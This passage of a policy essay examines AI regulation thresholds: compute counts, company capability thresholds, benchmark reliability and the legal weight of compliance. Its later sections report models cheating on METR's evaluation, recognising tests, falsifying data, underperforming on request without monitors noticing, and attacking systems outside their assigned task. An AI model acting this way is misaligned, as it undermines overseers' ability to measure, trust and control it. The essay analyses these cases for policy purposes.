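Pistillo and Villalobos propose closing some of the gaps by changing how compute is counted. The United States would include fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, and both jurisdictions would adjust for the compute a developer saves by reusing a model, which can be up to tenfold. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations might then count as 2 × 10^25. Transformer also suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model. Each correction makes the number a better proxy but harder to calculate and easier to dispute,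 which weakens one of the main reasons for using compute, its simplicity.

### Whether developers train to stay below a line

Van der Geest warns that some developers may deliberately stay just below the threshold, as we would expect from Goodhart's law. Ball explains why the incentive could be strong. Companies generally want to grow, so a bank is reluctant to shrink to avoid a rule for large banks. But AI companies already want to cut their compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

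Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute generally cuts the risk too, but this holds only for a given training method. They see better methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction is sound as far as motives go, but either way the regulator faces a capable model that falls below the threshold.

Neither van der Geest nor Ball names a developer that chose a smaller training run to avoid a legal duty. The growing number of models above 10^25 operations suggests that the threshold hasn't held back the largest companies. About 20 models had crossed it by the end of 2024, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. Those companies would lose far more by falling behind their rivals than by complying. A smaller developer planning a run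 of 1.1 × 10^25 operations has a much stronger reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24.

Researchers could check whether developers are keeping models just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by counting models in narrow bands on either side of it, before and after the EU adopted it. An unusual cluster just below the threshold, with a gap just above, would suggest that developers were responding to the law. However, companies often don't publish how much compute they used to train their models, and an outside estimate that is wrong by half could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Even a clear cluster wouldn't show that the models in it were dangerous.

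### Raising or lowering the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models.

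That aim implies a higher threshold, since the largest training runs keep growing. But if the purpose is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler give reasons to move the threshold in either direction. It should perhaps rise if models just above it prove harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in many small companies that can't easily afford to comply.

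Suppose the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 after three years. If efficiency had improved threefold a year, a developer could reproduce the original 10^25 model with about 270 times less compute than the new threshold, or about 2,200 times less if it had improved sixfold a year. The new threshold would still cover the most advanced models, but it would exempt many models with abilities that had once been enough to require testing.

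Ball objects both to raising the threshold as the frontier advances and to leaving it fixed. If governments raise it, he argues, the rules cover only the largest companies, which in his view already take safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability unregulated. If governments leave it fixed, the rules eventually cover much of the industry. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq. Testing 200 models would still be manageable if the tests were cheap, so whether a fixed threshold is workable depends partly on how much the rules require.

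The Transformer article proposes raising the compute threshold whenever testing finds nothing dangerous at the current level. This makes sense for spotting a new dangerous ability when it first appears, but the article expressly leaves open what to do once smaller models acquire the same ability.

An early draft of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with enough compute that they could be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks. The compute threshold would have fallen automatically as algorithms improved. But someone would have had to choose the benchmarks and predict the scores before training, and the legislature dropped the idea. The final bill set a fixed threshold, which a state agency would have updated from 2027, and a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model.

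SB 53, which replaced it, directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law each year, but the legislature would still have to act to change the number. According to *Trust but Verify*, California still has to work out which companies the law should cover as it implements the act. The report describes SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. If that is the law's main purpose, an imperfect threshold matters less, provided that somebody uses the evidence to correct it.

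The EU has the easier procedure but hasn't used it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although the Commission needs good criteria to catch dangerous models below the threshold. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The consolidated text of July 2026, which was still on the Commission's website in late November, keeps the threshold at 10^25.

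## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Developers need tests, not just a count of operations, to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold. People have to choose tests that represent the ability, decide which results would mean the threshold has been reached, and judge the results together. AI companies mostly do this themselves, under policies they wrote. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, catalogued 12 such policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

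### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened (strongly defended) target. Neither condition contains a number, and people could argue about what "many" and "hardened" mean.

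In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence, which included these tests:

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 programs do without seeing their source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 pieces of software like those OpenAI uses internally | 10 | 1 |
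| FrontierCyber, run by the security firm Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 86 | 34 |
| Trials supervised by OpenAI's experts | Break a widely used browser and an operating system, with no hints | Broke both | Not reported |

OpenAI gives no pass mark for Critical on any of these tests. The supervised trials most closely match the wording of the threshold. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break the official release. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

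On a strict reading, a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. A company in a hurry to release could have concluded in good faith that Astra was still below Critical. OpenAI interpreted its own wording cautiously, even though this was somewhat to its disadvantage.

The finding triggered safeguards. OpenAI encrypted the model, monitored its use inside the company and limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Other filters are supposed to catch what the model lets through. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including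 work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI still had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release, and it concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Critical level is a trigger threshold, while this decision works like an acceptance limit, and neither is defined by a number. The company's leaders made the decision after an internal advisory group gave its recommendation. They used a report that OpenAI publishes only in summary because the details could help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to trust OpenAI on the judgement that matters most to them.

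### Where the numbers come in

OpenAI's biology tests do have cut-offs, which it calls "indicative thresholds". A model counts as High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI thinks that laboratory skill is one of the main things holding novices back, so it tests whether models can solve laboratory problems:

| Test | Source of the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
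|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused many questions because OpenAI had trained it to avoid the subject, so a low score might reflect those refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct, which puts three of the four results above their cut-offs, but only two would be above if refusals counted as wrong. OpenAI treats Astra as High but gives no rule for how many of the four tests a model must pass, and it says laboratory studies could still change that conclusion.

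The cut-offs look more exact than they are. Beating the 80th percentile of 12 scientists means beating roughly the third best of them, and a different dozen could have produced a noticeably different cut-off. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI introduced three new tests and set their cut-offs through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says these cut-offs were difficult to set and expects to change them. Astra fell short on all three tests, and on a fourth that OpenAI kept from before. On one test of predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. If the survey had led OpenAI to set that cut-off at 0.35, Astra would have exceeded it and OpenAI would have had a much harder decision.

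### CB-1 and CB-2 at Anthropic

Anthropic defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, both in words rather than numbers. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop. In its public summaries of model reports, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

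The safeguards don't follow these two levels exactly. Opus 5.5 has broader protections than other CB-1 models, including limits on some biology research that could be used for harm as well as good. Anthropic took these extra precautions before the model reached the higher threshold. This is less abrupt than the flood map, where the insurance requirement ends at the line.

Anthropic also used the Opus 5.5 finding to judge other models. It reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 can't have reached CB-2 if Opus 5.5 hasn't, because Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests (167.93 against 169.12 on an overall index). It made a similar argument about the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 and assessed that model's weapons-related abilities only with automated tests, without human experts.

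This saves a lot of work and will usually be right. But if Anthropic is wrong about Opus 5.5, it may be wrong about the others too, much as four organisations accepted the Boeing 787's battery largely because of one test. A model that is weaker overall can also be stronger at a particular task. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did, although it struggled to design new sequences.

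### Putting the companies on one scale

The same model could be over the line at one company and under it at another. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three:

| Company | Threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | What the model can do |
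| OpenAI, Critical | The two conditions OpenAI applied to Astra | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much harm would result |
| Anthropic | None | |

Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities but hasn't committed to a level at which it must act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms, and the form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. A model can therefore have safeguards in practice without a threshold, but outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to.

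To compare the thresholds, Anterola and colleagues translate them all into expected harm. For each kind of attack, the yearly harm is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all kinds of attack. The total is then multiplied by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model online, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if people can download the model and remove its safeguards.

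Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $200 million. With help from an AI model, they make 20,000 attempts and 3 percent succeed, which costs $600 million. The model has added $400 million of harm a year. If the developer restricted access enough to cut exposure to a twentieth, the model would add $20 million. A threshold based on capability alone would treat the restricted and unrestricted releases alike.

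The real inputs are much less certain. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On its central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion, the damage figure California's law uses to define a catastrophe. That implies public access would add about $67 billion of harm. With the lowest baseline in the range, cutting exposure to 7.5 percent would be enough. The paper describes its inputs as illustrative and notes that it compares a yearly total with a legal figure for a single incident.

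The proposed minimum standard sensibly doesn't depend on the dollar figures. At its lowest level, a model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, within a fixed limit on computation, at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026. Then GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 in a newer evaluation.

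The threshold requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter. With the specified method, however, one success is always enough to meet that condition. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would cross the threshold in about 40 percent of ten-run tests. Ten failures, by the exact form of the rule of three, would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent. Success rates also rise with the computing budget and were still rising at the largest budget tested, so a model that never succeeds in the test might succeed for someone willing to spend more.

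For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues applied the same method but had too little evidence to set a minimum. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can estimate attempts and losses from surveys and police reports, but biological attacks are so rare that most of the formula's inputs would be guesses. They consider this result useful because it identifies the missing evidence. But the companies can't wait for that evidence, so they use verbal thresholds and expert surveys to decide without it.

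The third standard, for AI that automates AI research, involves measuring progress in AI, establishing its usual trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. It doesn't use expected harm, because faster research could worsen many different risks.

### How much scoring can matter

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

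| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. Each method can be defended. Counting cheating as failure follows the rules of the test, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats a flaw in the test as skill, though finding such flaws is a skill that a hacker needs. Leaving it out removes most of the information about long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take people about a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is a long extrapolation.

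METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but this outside check relied partly on the company's own results. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

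Benchmarks can also contain plain mistakes. OpenAI reports several in its account of Astra:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which asks for attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.
- The public grading program for another cyber test could not reliably tell whether an attack used the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second check.
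- In a biology test, models had to pick out the working proteins from five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test's software included the phrase "single_true".
- An earlier test of AI research ability included problems that no model could have solved under the test's conditions.

Remembered answers and leaked hints make a model look more capable than it is, while impossible questions make it look less capable. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and publishing these errors, most of which people found by reading through what the models had done instead of only recording the score.

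### Crash tests and AI tests

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that good benchmark results don't show how an AI model will behave in use, even when the tests are sound, and that regulation based on them "risks conferring false assurance". A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request determine how an AI model responds.

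In one study, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing things like capital letters, punctuation and the introductory sentence. They gave every version to 11 models, and another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percent between versions, and for one it varied by as much as 20 percent. Some models refused a request in one form but answered it in another that meant the same.

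The comparison slightly overstates how reliable car crash tests are. The small SUVs that did well on the driver's side didn't always do as well on the passenger's side. Physics helps predict a car's performance only for the variables that someone considered.

Testers can also generalise without understanding causes. Polling companies predict elections without knowing why each person votes as they do, because they sample from the people who will vote. If testers sampled fairly from the requests a model will receive, they could estimate its failure rate, or use the rule of three to put an upper bound on it if the sample contained no failures. This approach works fairly well for ordinary users but badly for attackers, who search for the wording that a sample would miss.

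Testers can also search for failures. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker keeps adjusting its approach, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. Similarly, reporting a model's worst result across the 20 versions used by Stanovsky and colleagues, instead of its average, could make a better benchmark. The models they tested were fairly small (7 to 70 billion parameters), so the exact percentages may not apply to the largest ones. None of these methods can guarantee safety, since the next attacker may try something new.

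For capability thresholds, though, the argument in *Beyond Benchmarks* is strong against findings that a model is below a threshold, such as the one on CB-2, but weak against findings that a model has crossed one. OpenAI needed no theory of generalisation to conclude that Astra could break the browser, because Astra had done it. A failure is much weaker evidence of what a model can't do, since better prompting, more time or further training might have led to success. OpenAI itself calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do.

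The researchers propose regulating by use. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis would require human oversight, while low-risk uses would require only warnings. They acknowledge that the human must not approve the system's outputs automatically. Their plan suits hospitals and courts better than general models, because criminals who use a chatbot to break into a bank will not register that use as high-risk.

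### Models that recognise a test

Crash tests have another advantage over tests of AI models, because a car can't recognize that it is being tested. The research group Apollo measured how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. According to OpenAI, this happened in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6 percent when Astra reasoned for longest.

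A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass the test and then misbehave in use. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not consider low rates like this substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days to examine it. Measured rates of test recognition could also understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

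Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in simulated cyber exercises. If Astra did this only because it had correctly identified the targets as fake, it might behave better with real ones. The institute is still studying this, and notes that other models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

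Capability tests have a similar weakness, since a model could deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI found that Astra can underperform when told to, without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this without being told to during the tests for the company's thresholds.

### Harm before release

Capability thresholds usually guide decisions about release, but a model can do harm before then. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into another organisation's real systems. Anthropic also disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity testing. It had rated the risk of its Opus 5 model acting in unintended ways as very low. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of this kind of risk to low, saying the incidents had made it less certain.

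Following their frameworks may have made the companies less careful during testing. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but it had applied them only where customers used the models. Its framework also requires safeguards during development for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical.

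It is unclear why staff left the safeguards off. They may have done so because a cyber test is meaningless if the model refuses to attack anything, because they trusted the barriers around the test, or by mistake. None of the companies reported that people took less care because a model was below a threshold. To find out, an investigator would need to check messages and risk assessments from before the incident to see whether anyone had cited the model's rating as a reason to take fewer precautions.

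After the incident, OpenAI built a test based on it, in which a model given very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. But in the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Six days after publishing its account of Astra, OpenAI expanded it to explain that a lack of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

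### Treating doubt as a crossing

Companies have sometimes responded to a threshold with more caution than the evidence required. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards that a positive finding would have required, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

OpenAI did much the same with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. More than three weeks before making a final finding, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release.

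OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. The threshold doesn't fully explain these decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening safeguards during training, the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and the two-week pause came after the break-in.

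Still, in both cases an uncertain result near a threshold made the company do more instead of giving it false assurance, and a written policy made the result harder to ignore. But the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have good reason to publicise their caution. If a company had doubts about another model and released it anyway, the public might never find out.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

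The companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category. It also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now plans a risk report every three to six months, broader in scope than the reports on individual models.

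This change made sense because the newest models were getting top marks on many of the old tests, so those tests could no longer show that a model was below a threshold. But it is easier to check whether a company kept to a threshold than whether it weighed the risks well. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process for deciding was "breaking down", and doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

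The CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, under version 3.3 of the policy it instead concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas found the change in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic calls it a clarification.

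In June, Anthropic assessed a later model, Mythos 5, and decided that it had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds closer to the old wording than to the new one, so the rewording may have affected the result. This doesn't mean that Anthropic changed the wording for that purpose. People often discover what a definition should have said only when they apply it to a real case. Anthropic has also since given Opus 5.5 stronger safeguards than CB-1 alone would require.

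A company could remove much of this doubt by reporting its findings under both the old and the new rules, as OpenAI did when it replaced two of its tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI says it began looking for replacements before it started testing Astra, and it published Astra's results on the old tests one last time. Astra scored 0 percent on one, against a cut-off of 30, and 11 percent on the other, against a cut-off of 90, so changing the tests did not affect the finding.

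## Legal protection for those who comply

When OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, it was applying its own policy, which doesn't bind a court. Someone harmed by a criminal who had used Astra could still sue and argue that a careful company would have done more. Lawmakers can weaken that argument by giving compliance legal weight, and they can do so to different degrees:

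| Legal effect of compliance | What it means in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Evidence of due care | The jury considers it along with everything else |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the company took care until the injured person brings evidence to the contrary |
| Affirmative defence | A company that proves it complied wins, even if it was careless |
| Pre-emption | A higher law, usually a federal one, bars the claim |

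With an affirmative defence or pre-emption, compliance formally substitutes for safety, because once the company has shown that it met the requirement, nobody in the case has to decide whether the product was safe.

### The American starting point

In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up warnings of the storm. Few tug owners supplied receivers, so the owner had followed the custom of the trade. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful precaution, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

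American courts usually treat official safety rules similarly. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of product liability law that judges often follow, a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule meant to reduce the risk in question. If the product meets the rule, the court should consider that but may still find the product defective. This is sensible because most safety rules set a minimum and cover only some of a product's hazards.

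As an exception, the Restatement's commentary allows a court to treat compliance as conclusive if the rule is recent, addresses the exact point in dispute and came from a thorough, expert process. England's Class 0 would have failed at least the first two conditions at Grenfell, because it was decades old and rated only the surface of a panel.

Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, a manufacturer that met a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable. The injured person can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. The second condition matters because a manufacturer often knows about a danger before the regulator does.

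Pre-emption gives the strongest protection, as in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A doctor was using a balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The label gave a maximum pressure of 8 atmospheres, but the doctor inflated the balloon to 10 and it burst. Riegel sued the manufacturer over the design and the label, both of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The Supreme Court ruled by eight to one that federal law barred the claims, because a verdict for Riegel would in effect have added a state requirement to the federal ones.

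The depth of the FDA's review helps explain the result. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind. In 1996 the Court had allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker part that reached the market by a quicker route, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked that a device resembled an existing one. Under *Riegel*, patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules, but new evidence that an approved design is dangerous doesn't by itself allow a lawsuit. Manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can withdraw its approval, but the manufacturer keeps its protection until the agency does so.

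### Whether compliance should protect a company

The best argument for strong protection is that a regulator may judge a product better than a jury can. In *Riegel*, Justice Scalia pointed out that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA considers both. Strong protection also keeps a fixed rule predictable, because juries in fifty states can't decide afterwards that it should have been stricter.

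Where certification is voluntary, legal protection can also be an incentive to accept it. In 2025, California legislators considered an early draft of SB 813 that would have given an affirmative defence to anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model, provided that a private body had certified the model and the certificate was in force at the time. The draft excluded only intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency and that developers would have a reason to meet them.

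The committee's staff thought the reward was much too large. They imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The certifiers would also compete for customers and might lower their standards to attract them. The staff thought the trust of customers and government buyers could be enough of a reward for getting certified.

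Consumer lawyers added that the defence was unnecessary. If the certifier's standards were good, a developer could already use its compliance to persuade a court that it had been careful. The defence would therefore matter most when the standards were poor. The argument is strong, but it assumes that courts can tell good standards from poor ones, which the defence's supporters doubt.

Protection also affects whether a company looks for hazards that the rule omits. Suppose a certified developer could spend $2 million testing for one. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the hazard exists. If it does, fixing it costs $1 million, and leaving it would cause $50 million of injuries. Testing and fixing then cost $2.1 million on average and prevent an average of $5 million in injuries, so the test is clearly worthwhile for society. Whether it is worthwhile for the developer depends on how likely it is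 to have to pay for the injuries (the percentages below are invented):

| Legal effect of compliance | Chance that the developer pays | Average cost to the developer of not testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of due care | 80% | $4 million | Test |
| Rebuttable presumption | 50% | $2.5 million | Test |
| Affirmative defence | 5% | $250,000 | Don't test |

In this example, the developer stops testing once its chance of having to pay damages falls below 42 percent. Ordinary liability doesn't always produce enough testing either. If the chance that the hazard exists were 1 in 20, a developer with an 80 percent chance of having to pay would save a little money by not testing, even though the test would prevent more harm than it cost.

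The exception for intentional misconduct could have made matters worse. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff observed that it would give a company using a certified model a reason not to examine the model's dangers, so that nobody could later show the company had caused harm on purpose. Ordinary negligence law also discourages companies from looking to some extent, because their own test results can become evidence against them, but it can also hold a company liable for failing to examine dangers it should have examined. The staff argued from hypothetical cases rather than data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

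### What AI developers gain by complying

None of the main schemes now in place for AI offers a developer anything like the early SB 813:

| Scheme | What a compliant developer gains | Who checks | If new evidence of danger appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, harmonised standards | Authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers | For most high-risk systems, the developer itself; authorities can investigate | Authorities can demand action even if the system complies |
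| EU AI Act, code of practice | An accepted way to show that it meets its duties | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can demand more safeguards or withdraw the model from the market |
| California, SB 813 | A court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case | An auditor that the developer hires | The court can weigh it against the audit |
| California, AB 1405 | A report from a registered auditor, with no special weight in court | The auditor; the state handles complaints about auditors | No clause requires the auditor to update the report |
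| White House accord | No legal benefit | The company's own team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company has promised to fix the problem |

In Illinois, passing the yearly outside audit will mainly serve to meet a large developer's duty to have one. A clean audit would normally also be evidence of care in a lawsuit, but that evidence should weaken as the model changes. Yearly audits limit how old the finding can get, but a developer can release several models between audits. Illinois, like California and New York, lets developers meet some duties through equivalent federal standards. This spares a company duplicate paperwork but gives it no defence against someone its model has injured.

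### The European presumption

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the developer meets the Act's requirements. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. If a standard deals with accuracy but omits cybersecurity, a developer that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements.

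Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company that makes a high-risk biometric system, such as one that recognises faces, may check the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it has to hire an independent assessor. Complying with the standards therefore reduces the outside scrutiny that might reveal a flaw in them.

Companies that make general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. The Commission may take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

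However, Article 82 of the Act covers high-risk systems that comply with every requirement but still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A national authority that finds such a system can order the company to remove the danger or withdraw the system. Few of the rules in earlier cases included such an explicit power. It would have been useful at Ronan Point, where the building complied with the byelaws but one corner collapsed.

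The presumption also doesn't protect a company from claims by people its product injures. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Much like the American Restatement, it gives more weight to violations than to compliance. A court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury, but treats compliance only as one factor to consider.

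### What California enacted

SB 813 lost its legal protection in stages. In April 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified model's developer had taken due care. Other companies that used the model would no longer benefit, and an injured person could rebut the presumption with contrary evidence. Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

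The governor signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is the weakest legal effect on the scale, and a court would probably have treated the audit in much the same way without the Act.

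Under the clause, the fact that an audit took place is relevant, whatever the audit found. A developer could tell a jury that it had hired auditors, and the injured person could reply that the auditors had found problems. The early draft required a valid certificate at the time of the injury, but the clause sets no time limit. A developer could bring up an audit of an older version of its model, and the other side would have to explain why that audit no longer mattered much.

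Legislators also changed the definition of a covered audit, the kind these auditors conduct. An earlier version would have had auditors check whether a model met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. The enacted version has them check the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A company with excellent controls could still have a dangerous model. But legislators had also dropped the plan for the state to write minimum safety standards, so even under the earlier definition, auditors would have had few official requirements to test a model against.

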